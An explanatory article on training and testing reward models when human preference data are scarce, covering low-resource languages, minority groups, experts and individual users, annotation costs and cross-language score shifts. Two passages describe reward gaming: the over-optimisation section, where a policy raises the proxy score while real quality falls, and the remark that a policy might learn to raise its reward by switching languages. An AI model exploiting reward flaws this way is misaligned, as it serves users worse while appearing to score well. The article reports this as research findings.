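# Reward modelling with scarce preference data: low-resource languages, communities and individual users

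## What a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers of language models use one because training requires far more judgements than people could give. A limited number of people compare responses, the reward model learns from their choices, and developers then use its scores in place of further human judgements. This process is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known through ChatGPT.

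Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure of RLHF. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model towards responses that score highly. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, have their own form of reinforcement learning. Preference data still matters for what no program can check, which Lambert describes as largely style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These preferences can differ between speakers of different languages and between individuals in the same community.

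### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a shop worker asks a chatbot how to request a day off. Response A is three plain sentences, response B is a page with headings, and an annotator picks A. The comparison (or preference pair) contains the prompt, the two responses and the label. It does not record how much better A was, or why, and many datasets also leave out who chose.

The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A a function of the difference between the two scores:

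P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so a score gap of 0 means a 50% predicted preference, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises a loss, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives for a single comparison as −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)). The loss is 0.31 if the model already scores the preferred response 1 point higher, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so a confident mistake changes the model most.

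A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. It starts with what the language model has already learned about the language, so it only has to learn from the comparisons what people like. When the language model is weak in a language, the reward model has to learn more from the comparisons.

Only differences between a reward model's scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so developers cannot interpret a score of 3.2 on its own or compare it with a score on another prompt. They test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the preferred response higher.

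### What the scores are for

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of reward models by stage. Developers filter training data with a reward model by keeping only the highest-scoring responses. They also use one when the finished system answers. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses and the user sees the one with the highest score. The third use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model (here called the policy) so that it produces high-scoring responses directly. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

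Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs the same comparisons as reward modelling but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the policy that maximises score minus penalty gives each response its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), up to a constant for the prompt. A response's score r therefore equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the response's probability under the new policy and π₀ its probability under the old one. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels. The resulting loss on the language model is −log σ(β log(π/π₀) for the preferred response − β log(π/π₀) for the other). Training on it raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected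 ones, most strongly when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

### What happens when people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes one underlying score for each response. Suppose 80% of annotators consistently prefer response A to a prompt and 20% consistently prefer response B. If d is A's score minus B's, the average loss is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, or d = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The fitted model gives the exact probability that a random annotator will choose A, but it ranks A above B for everyone. It is therefore wrong for every annotator in the minority, and its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same pool would only make the estimate of d more precise.

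Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the pooled loss is smallest at the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the labels. They also derived a lower bound on the mismatch between a group's preferences and the pooled model. This bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the labels shrinks. In their experiment on film reviews, a majority wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text and ignored brevity. Pooling does no better when preferences are evenly split. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe one user who wants formal answers and another who wants casual ones. The pooled scores for the two styles come out roughly equal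 and serve neither user.

A developer cannot tell from 80% accuracy whether a minority of annotators consistently disagrees, because the pooled labels would look the same if every annotator picked A four times in five. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Public datasets often don't allow even a rough check. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), HelpSteer2 releases aggregated scores without annotator identities, while PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item.

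Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot for a user base in which perhaps 80% of students come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes it. If, to use invented numbers, the removal gave each richer student 1 unit of utility and took 10 from each poorer student, the average effect would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, yet four labels in five would favour it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. Borda count is a voting rule that gives annotators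 a reason to misreport their preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) treats the pooled scores as the utility of a "mythical" representative user and measures the damage as the best average utility a policy could reach divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves.

Pooling annotators' comparisons can also make a reward model mispredict their choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a model that fits each individual need not fit the population. Suppose half the annotators see a reward gap of 4 between A and B and another gap of 4 between B and C, while the other half are indifferent among all three. About 74% of choices then favour A over B, and 74% favour B over C. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to those two pairs would predict that 89% of choices favour A over C, but the true figure is 75%.

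### Why optimisation makes errors worse

A wrong ranking does more harm when a policy is trained on it than when it is only used to measure accuracy. In the 80/20 case, if the policy starts out producing A and B equally often, the formula behind DPO gives odds of 4^(1/β) to 1 in favour of A after optimisation. At β = 1 the policy reproduces the 80/20 split. At β = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they are about a million to 1. Best-of-16 selection returns B only if all sixteen candidates are B, which happens on average once in 65,536 prompts. So the response that a fifth of the annotators prefer can almost disappear from the output, even though the reward model estimated their share correctly.

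Ordinary estimation errors grow under optimisation as well. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest of many scores favours both. Past some point the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying for human labels at every step. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and optimised against the proxies. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed d(a − b·d), where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which equals log N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. In those experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons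 did little better than chance, whatever their size. Four times as much fresh data improved the results, but training on the same data four times did not.

Those were GPT-3-era models, and newer work finds a smoother relationship between data and gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, which rises only about 1.4-fold over that 500-fold range. In the paper's theory, the safe KL budget grows like log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1 for large N, best-of-N with a tenth of the data can safely choose among about a tenth as many candidates.

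The finding is encouraging for anyone with little data, because the early comparisons produce most of the gain, but it calls for caution. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, so they reflect a single, consistent set of preferences. Each prompt also had 300 comparisons, so the smallest run covered only two prompts, and a real annotation project is unlikely to be designed this way. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences as a next step.

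The problem persists with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

### Three things that pluralism can mean

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to represent differing preferences in an AI system without averaging them into one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues distinguished three forms in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

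Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three forms of pluralism by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. The Overton version presents the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access. The steerable version bases its answer on a priority it is given, in this case people with limited mobility. If residents split 50/30/20 over the options, the distributional version gives the three answers in those proportions.

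Each form of pluralism requires something different from a reward model. For Overton pluralism, the scores must favour responses that cover the supported views. Somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a careless choice produces false balance. For steerable pluralism, the score must depend on the stated perspective. This requires labels from people who hold that perspective; without them, the system falls back on stereotypes. Distributional pluralism requires population shares, which a policy that only maximises one score will not reproduce, as the 80/20 odds show.

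A model can match a population's overall preference shares and still misrepresent the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but the model predicts 20% and 80%. The overall share of 50% is correct, while each group's share is off by 60 percentage points. Splitting the population into smaller groups would expose such errors, but it leaves fewer respondents in each group.

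Whether fitting a model to one person counts as pluralism depends on the definition. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, because predicting one user well is no evidence about a population. Their distinction is more useful for testing, since showing that a model predicts one user takes different data from showing that it predicts a population.

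### Four kinds of scarcity

"Too little preference data" can mean several shortages. A low-resource language has few prompts written by its speakers, few annotators under contract, and often no responses good enough to make a comparison informative. The underlying language model was also trained on little text in the language, so the reward model starts from a weak base.

A community that shares a widely spoken language with others has plenty of text, and its members may already have labelled some of the pooled data. But developers have no record of which labels came from the community, and too few of those labels to outweigh the rest of the pool or to estimate the community's preferences separately.

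In a specialist domain such as medicine or law, prompts and fluent responses are easy to obtain, but qualified judges are scarce. A lay annotator can say which of two answers about drug dosage reads better, but can't reliably say which one is safe. Experts can disagree too. In one corpus that *Whose Gold?* examines, the two experts who labelled an item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

A reward model may have hundreds of thousands of comparisons from other people but only a handful from an individual user, too few to show the same preference repeatedly. Lee and colleagues note that PRISM's users average 5.7 conversations. If someone picks the shorter answer in four comparisons out of five, an exact 95% confidence interval for how often they prefer shorter answers runs from about 28% to over 99%. Personalised reward models narrow that range by using data from other users, so their accuracy depends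 on how closely those users resemble this one.

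## Why human comparisons run out: price, speed and numbers needed

Paying people for more comparisons would ease most of these shortages. Whether a project can afford it depends on what each comparison costs, how fast annotators work and how many comparisons a reward model needs. Published figures are rare, and *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) notes that developers of leading language models usually do not disclose what they pay for human annotation.

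### What one comparison costs

The most detailed account is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Skywork AI, a company that publishes open reward models. Each labelled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took an annotator between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. The price does not include producing the prompts and responses, which came from public datasets, and some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay. If the $0.70 pairs were the five-minute ones, the work paid $8.40 an hour, and a project with higher wages would pay more per comparison.

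Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30, against one or two cents for a synthetic one. They based this on a 2022 project in which Ganguli and colleagues spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful answers from language models, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 for each of the 39,000 to 45,000 samples. The estimate is for commissioning similar data and covers only the annotators' labour, not recruitment, training or quality checks.

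Liu and colleagues report that fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Over 95% of the pairs in their dataset are in English. The annotators could also consult search engines and strong language models, tools that help less in languages they handle badly.

### What experts cost

*ProMedical* (2026) paid ten physicians with at least five years of clinical practice $4 per item, about three times the crowdworker estimate. When annotators disagreed about a preference label, a third, senior physician decided.

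American lawyers are more expensive still. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores (points awarded against a list of criteria) from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. They value the lawyers' time at about $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for the rest. Much of the work was pro bono, so nobody paid that sum. The comparisons took less than half as long as the rubric scores, so if both drew on the same mix of lawyers, the time spent on each comparison was worth less than about $11 on average.

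Other projects paid experts much less, though for tasks other than comparing responses. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese annotation service paid two reviewers with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $30 an hour to revise and evaluate questions and answers. At hourly rates from $15 to $1,000, a five-minute comparison would cost between $1.25 and $83, so a developer can't set a meaningful budget for expert data until it knows which experts it needs.

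Expert work is also slow. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a medical fact-checking study, took four weeks to recruit five experts from 117 proposals on the freelance platform Upwork. The experts earned $22 to $35 an hour and spent about 20 minutes on each claim. If all five had worked 20 hours a week, the most any of them did, they would have finished only about 300 claims a week.

Some projects collect a few expert labels and train a model to produce the rest. In *MedGUIDE* (2025), six experts scored 500 medical questions, about 3% of the total, and a reward model trained on those scores rated the other 15,500.

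### How the error falls as comparisons accumulate

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a simplified reward model. A language model turns each prompt and response into d numbers, called features, which stay fixed. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and training estimates only the weights. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and n is the number of comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

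error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The constant C depends on how large the scores can get. The error is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gap over the pairs in the data. Ignoring the small log term, it scales as the square root of d/n. This is roughly because the n comparisons are shared among d weights, and the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of observations.

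Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. If 10,000 comparisons left a typical error of 0.4 in the score gap, 40,000 would leave 0.2 and a million would leave 0.04. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a better rate than √(d/n) for every problem of this kind. A developer with few comparisons can still lower the error by reducing d, for example by using other data to work out which features matter.

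The formula describes the error on pairs like those in the data. To show that a policy trained on the scores will also be good, Zhu and colleagues need to assume coverage, which means that the comparisons vary along the features that distinguish the best responses. Suppose a language marks respect in its verbs, but both responses in every pair use the same level of respect. The developer then can't learn from the comparisons which level users want, however many it buys.

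Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the response with the highest estimated score falls short of the best expected reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. With a more cautious method, which lowers the scores of responses that rarely appear in the data, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

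In practice, developers usually train the reward model's features as well, so the theorem is only a guide. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. When a language model represents a language badly, its features may miss something that speakers care about, and more comparisons will not remove that error.

Disagreement between annotators raises the number of comparisons needed. Zhu and colleagues mention a version of the Bradley–Terry model that divides all the scores by a temperature, so that a higher temperature means noisier choices. When one response scores 1 point higher than another, raising the temperature from 1 (the ordinary model) to 2 lowers its chance of being chosen from 73% to 62%. Measuring the gap equally precisely then takes about 3.3 times as many comparisons, and this factor approaches four for very small gaps.

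The amount of noise in human comparisons depends on the task. Two members of Banerjee and colleagues' team judged 50 pairs for helpfulness and 50 for summarisation, and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summarisation pairs. Experts' judgements are noisy too. Yang and colleagues gave lawyers outputs deliberately generated at three levels of quality, and the lawyers preferred the better output only about 67% of the time. However, rankings that combined about 51 comparisons per task had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order.

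### How many are enough

The theorem shows how the number of comparisons needed grows, but it can't be used to calculate that number because C is unknown in practice. Experiments give rough reference points for particular models and tasks. Gao and colleagues' older reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do clearly better than chance. For a strong general-purpose reward model, Liu and colleagues suggest on the order of 100,000 carefully selected pairs with human-verified labels.

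Small amounts of preference data can be poor value for money. Raghavendra and colleagues divided fixed data budgets between example answers and comparisons, and found that with fewer than 1,000 training examples in total, models did best when the whole budget went to example answers. In one experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open language model, on human-labelled summaries, first using the preferred summaries as examples and then applying DPO. The model's win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% with 230 comparisons. It recovered at about 6,000 comparisons and reached 52% at 10,000. Both studies trained language models directly, so their thresholds may not hold for a separate reward model.

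### The bill for fifty languages, and for one user

Ten thousand comparisons is thus a modest target for one language. The table shows the cost of collecting that many at the prices above, and of collecting four times as many to halve the error.

| Price per comparison | 10,000 in one language | 10,000 in each of 50 languages | 40,000 in each of 50 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (Skywork, low) | $1,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
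| $0.70 (Skywork, high) | $7,000 | $350,000 | $1.4 million |
| $1.30 (crowdworker estimate) | $13,000 | $650,000 | $2.6 million |
| $4.00 (physicians) | $40,000 | $2 million | $8 million |

A large AI company could afford $650,000, but few university groups or language communities could. A team working at Skywork's pace would also need three to five weeks for one language and three to five years for all fifty. Fifty teams working in parallel could finish within weeks, but they would need up to a thousand annotators.

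Collecting human comparisons is impractical for individual users, because nobody else can supply their labels. At 10 seconds each, the fastest time Liu and colleagues report, 10,000 comparisons would take one person 28 hours without a break. At one minute each, they would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. A company could pay a few research participants to do this, but it could not expect it of every chatbot user, and higher pay would not shorten the work. For a million users, 10,000 comparisons each at $1.30 per comparison would cost $13 billion.

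A user willing to give ten minutes can make ten comparisons at one minute each. By the square-root law, the error would be about 32 times as large as with 10,000 comparisons, which is why personalised reward models rely on other users' data.

### Why money alone does not find annotators

The budget for fifty languages assumes that annotators are available at the same price everywhere. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) found otherwise when they collected hate-speech labels for tweets in 15 African languages for *AfriHate*. They report that ordinary crowdsourcing was impractical because platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific lacked annotators for African languages. Instead, they recruited and trained native speakers, with another native speaker in each language to oversee quality. Seven of the languages had only three annotators each, and the largest group had eleven.

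Comparing two long responses is a different task from labelling a tweet, but a developer has to find the same people to do it. Money helps if it is spent on local recruitment and training, though the developer has to spend it before collecting any labels, and again for every language.

Finding texts to label was also hard. Twitter's data interface supported only two of the languages, so Muhammad and colleagues searched by keyword, account and location, and built their own tool to identify each tweet's language.

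Collecting more labels from a small group of annotators also has limited value. If 80% of a language's speakers prefer one style and 20% another, three randomly chosen annotators will all belong to the majority 51% of the time. More labels from those three would then provide no information about the minority's preferences. With eleven annotators, the chance of missing the minority falls to 9%.

Fluency may not be enough either. Muhammad and colleagues note that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so an annotator from one region could misjudge a text from the other.

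### Whether labels are the real bottleneck

A reward model can also fail because its labels are wrong, or because the two responses in each pair are so similar that a label provides little information.

There is good evidence that label quality matters. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers 385,000 preferences from votes on Reddit comments. In all three model families, the trained models had lower win rates than the untrained ones. Restricting the topics and filtering by vote score did not bring the results up to those from better human data. Reddit votes reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, so collecting more of them would repeat the same bias. The style of forum comments, which differs from a chatbot's, may also have lowered the win rates.

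Liu and colleagues, who found that 12 million unchecked pairs added almost nothing, also varied how the same annotators worked. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. That gain is too small to interpret, because the three sets of pairs in the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The score rose to 72.1 when the annotators also had descriptions of what the user wanted and guidelines for each pair, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models.

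Comparing similar responses also wastes labels. Liu and colleagues' annotators saw pairs in which both responses asked the user for clarification and differed only in wording. In Zhu and colleagues' model, if the features of the two responses in each pair differ half as much, it takes about four times as many comparisons to estimate the weights equally well.

For English, the number of labels is probably not the main constraint. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million pairs from public sources, and the gains came from checking them. Most other languages have far less data to check. English and Chinese make up about 97.5% of that collection, which leaves at most about a million pairs for all other languages combined, including German, French and Spanish. Languages with no comparisons need new data before better checking can help.

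Label quality still matters when a project can afford only a few thousand comparisons. Random mistakes raise the number needed, as a higher temperature does, and buying more labels doesn't remove systematic mistakes. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) describes one way to get stable labels in law. Legal annotators write criteria for each task, and software scores the candidate responses against them. The dataset keeps a pair only if the scores differ clearly and a human annotator then agrees with the ranking. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the close cases in which a lawyer's judgement would add most.

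## Testing whether an existing reward model works for a language, a community or a user

Before paying for training data, a developer should check whether an existing reward model is good enough. The developer first obtains comparisons from speakers of the language and measures the model's pairwise accuracy on them, then checks whether scores in this language are at the same level as in others, and finally repeats the measurements for groups within the population. A model with high pairwise accuracy may still fail the later checks.

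### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a reward model ranks 70 of 100 test comparisons correctly. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either way, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. About 320 comparisons would narrow the interval to 5 points either way, and about 900 to 3 points. At the crowdworker estimate of $1.30 each, 900 comparisons cost about $1,170, less than a tenth of the cost of 10,000 training comparisons.

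The calculation assumes independent comparisons. A hundred pairs built from ten prompts contain less information than a hundred pairs each built from a different prompt, so the real interval is wider.

When each pair has only one label, disagreement between annotators also limits the accuracy a reward model can score on the test set. If annotators split 80/20 on each pair, the limit is 80%. Using the majority of three independent labels per pair would raise it to about 90%, at three times the price. A developer who can't afford this can have a second annotator label part of the test set to estimate how much of the error comes from the labels.

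### What a translated test set can measure

The easiest test set to build is a translation of an English one. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) made *M-RewardBench* by translating RewardBench, an English benchmark of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. It covers 23 languages including English, counting Chinese in two scripts as one language.

Google Translate produced the translations, and people checked them. The team removed items with several translation errors, items that make sense only in English (such as a request for two rhymes for "moon"), and some programming tasks. This left 2,869 comparisons per language. A separate part contains 800 comparisons between rival translations to and from German and Chinese, based on human translators' ratings.

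To test whether the English labels still applied after translation, Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers to choose between the translated responses. The speakers' agreement with the labels rose from 84.1% of items before the filtering and refinement to 94.2% afterwards in Hindi, from 86.7% to 95.3% in Indonesian, and from 80.0% to 98.0% in Spanish.

The later figures are weaker evidence than they look. Most disagreements concerned safety items on which a speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels to fit the items' purpose. One Indonesian item in their case study asks about preparing valerian or kava root for anxiety; one response refuses and the other gives instructions. Speakers might reasonably differ from American annotators about which response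 is better, but the test cannot detect this difference if the researchers correct the speakers' answers.

The results still showed large differences between models. All the models did worse on average in the other languages than in English. Accuracy fell by about 3 points for LLM judges and by more than 8 for ordinary reward models and for models trained with DPO. Tülu 2.5 13B, an open reward model, scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi, not far above chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so a developer should rerun the test on current ones.

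Models also scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google translations than on those from a weaker system, so a low score may partly reflect the translation. The benchmark includes only languages it classes as high- or medium-resource, so a good score is no evidence that a model works for a language with almost no training text.

Translated items also keep the subject matter of the originals, and Gureja and colleagues state that their benchmark does not explicitly test cultural preferences. On knowledge tests, subject matter can change how models rank. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 language models on translated versions of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test, and on tests created in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was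 as high as 0.89 where the local test overlapped with the school curriculum, but 0.51 for facts about Sweden. Ignoring ties, the translated and local tests put about 95% of model pairs in the same order in the first case and about 75% in the second.

The Swedish facts test was also the only one with open-ended questions, so its format may explain part of the gap. None of these tests measured preferences. A translated benchmark is therefore best used to reject models that do badly. If a model passes, the developer still needs to test it on prompts written by speakers, with labels from speakers or from an LLM judge whose agreement with native speakers has been tested.

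### Testing cultural knowledge

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark, to test some of what translation misses. CARB covers ten cultures, each with its own language, in four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language use such as idioms. It has 8,576 sets of four responses, and the reward model must give the highest score to the one good response in each set. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

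The prompts draw on sources such as the World Values Survey, collections of idioms and multilingual datasets of toxic text. Strong language models wrote the good responses using the relevant cultural reference. For the bad ones, the researchers deliberately gave models a mismatched reference. Three annotators checked 200 sets per culture, with over 80% agreement.

The best model evaluated, Qwen3-235B used as an LLM judge, averaged 76.5%. It had to choose the correct response over three alternatives each time, so this would mean a pairwise accuracy of about 91% if the three comparisons were independent. Its score ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. The best ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 73.0%. Across models, safety was the easiest domain and values the hardest.

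CARB also predicted performance after training better than M-RewardBench did. Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train separate copies of one language model, then tested the copies on three sets of cultural questions. Accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results, against less than 10% for M-RewardBench. GPT-4o graded two of the three sets and had also helped write and translate CARB's prompts, so some of the agreement between CARB and the results may come from GPT-4o's biases.

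CARB still relies partly on translation, because some of its source material was in English. Its bad responses are also inaccurate about the culture, so it tests knowledge more than preferences. A model could recognise a wrong description of a wedding custom and still misjudge how formal an answer speakers want.

Even when a reward model chooses the correct response, it may not be relying on the cultural content. In robustness tests, Zhang and colleagues found that surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, influenced most reward models more than the cultural content did. Their remedy, Think-as-Locals, uses reinforcement learning to train an LLM judge to write criteria grounded in the culture before it chooses a response. It rewards the judge for writing good criteria and for choosing the response labelled as better. They report that this reduced the influence of surface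 features and improved the judge's cultural awareness. The method needs reliable labels for each culture, which many low-resource languages lack.

### Comparing score levels across languages

A reward model can rank responses correctly in two languages and still give systematically higher scores in one of them. Suppose it adds a constant b to every score in Ukrainian. Pairwise accuracy stays the same, because it depends only on differences between scores. But a filter that accepts responses that score above a threshold t now accepts any Ukrainian response that would have scored above t − b without the addition.

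In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) looked for such shifts in four reward models and four LLM judges. All eight scored the same prompts and responses in the 23 languages of RewardBench and its translation, with about 400 items per language. The study used only the responses that the original labels marked as worse, because their scores varied more.

The judges' average scores on a scale from 1 to 5 ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. With the reward models, English scored lowest and Greek highest. Zhou and colleagues tested whether scores followed the amount of training data, using each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large archive of web text. Languages with less text tended to score higher with the reward models. The Spearman correlation between share and average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were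 exact opposites. The association was weaker for the four judges, but two newer ones, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also showed it, with correlations between −0.58 and −0.73.

Zhou and colleagues then set one threshold for each evaluator and prompt category, at the median score. For the reward models, the share of responses above the threshold differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. They describe pairwise accuracy as above 90%, but the four reward models averaged between 83% and 91% on the chat and safety items. Even among results with accuracy above 95%, the share above the threshold differed by up to 34 points, so inaccurate rankings cannot be the whole cause.

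Skywork-LLaMA-8B, one of the reward models, illustrates the problem on the safety items:

| Language | Pairwise accuracy | Responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 23% |
| Ukrainian | 87% | 67% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably approve the model for both languages. With about 100 safety items per language, the 6-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The 44-point difference in acceptance could not. (It slightly exceeds the stated maximum of 43, which appears to be an average over the four reward models.)

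One prompt was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech. In both languages, the model correctly gave a higher score to the response that challenged the premise. But the response that accepted the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap that large between two responses to the same prompt would mean that the higher-scoring one wins more than 99.9% of the time.

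Some of the worse responses in the safety data are needless refusals of harmless requests, so the 67% is not a rate of harmful answers. Still, a safety filter with this shift would let through more of the responses it should block in Ukrainian than in English. The shift could also distort reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to raise its reward by switching languages. A constant shift would not affect best-of-N selection among responses in a single language.

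The experiment required the same text in every language, but the translations may not have matched exactly. Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as translated by professionals, but its creators used Google Translate and then checked the output. English scored lowest with the reward models and was the only language with untranslated text, so translation may have contributed to the difference between English and the rest. It does not obviously explain the trend among the other 22 languages.

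### Whether uncertainty explains the shift

Language models usually perform worse in lower-resource languages, so higher scores there are surprising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator is less sure what good text looks like in an unfamiliar language and therefore scores it more generously. They measured uncertainty by the total negative log-likelihood of a response:

NLL = −Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

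The sum is larger when the underlying language model assigns the text a lower probability. Across all four reward models pooled, languages with a higher average NLL also had higher average scores (correlation +0.81). For the individual models, the correlation ranged from +0.35 to +0.67, and the lowest was not statistically significant.

The total also depends on how many tokens a text contains. Under one model it was 2.6 times as large for Hebrew as for English, yet the average per token was almost the same, so nearly all of the difference came from Hebrew text being split into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues regard that splitting as part of what makes a language unfamiliar to the model. But reward models often favour longer responses, so having more tokens might raise scores even without uncertainty. Measures that don't use token probabilities support the uncertainty explanation better.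 For two of the LLM judges, for example, languages in which repeated judgements of the same item disagreed more also received higher scores, with correlations of +0.68 and +0.65.

Uncertainty does not explain the whole shift. In 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and task category, knowing the language still improved the prediction of a response's score after the researchers controlled for NLL. Within a single language, harder text did not consistently score higher, and on chat prompts the relationship was mostly negative. The evidence is all correlational, so it does not establish the cause.

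A developer can run the check without knowing the cause. It requires parallel texts in both languages but no preference labels, and it shows whether one threshold accepts similar shares of the texts in each language. Using a separate threshold for each language requires identifying each text's language correctly.

### Testing groups within a language

Overall accuracy, like overall preference shares, can hide a group for whom the model works badly. For example, if a reward model is 85% accurate for speakers of the standard variety and 60% accurate for speakers of a dialect, its overall accuracy is still 82.5% when dialect speakers supply 10% of the test set and standard speakers supply the rest.

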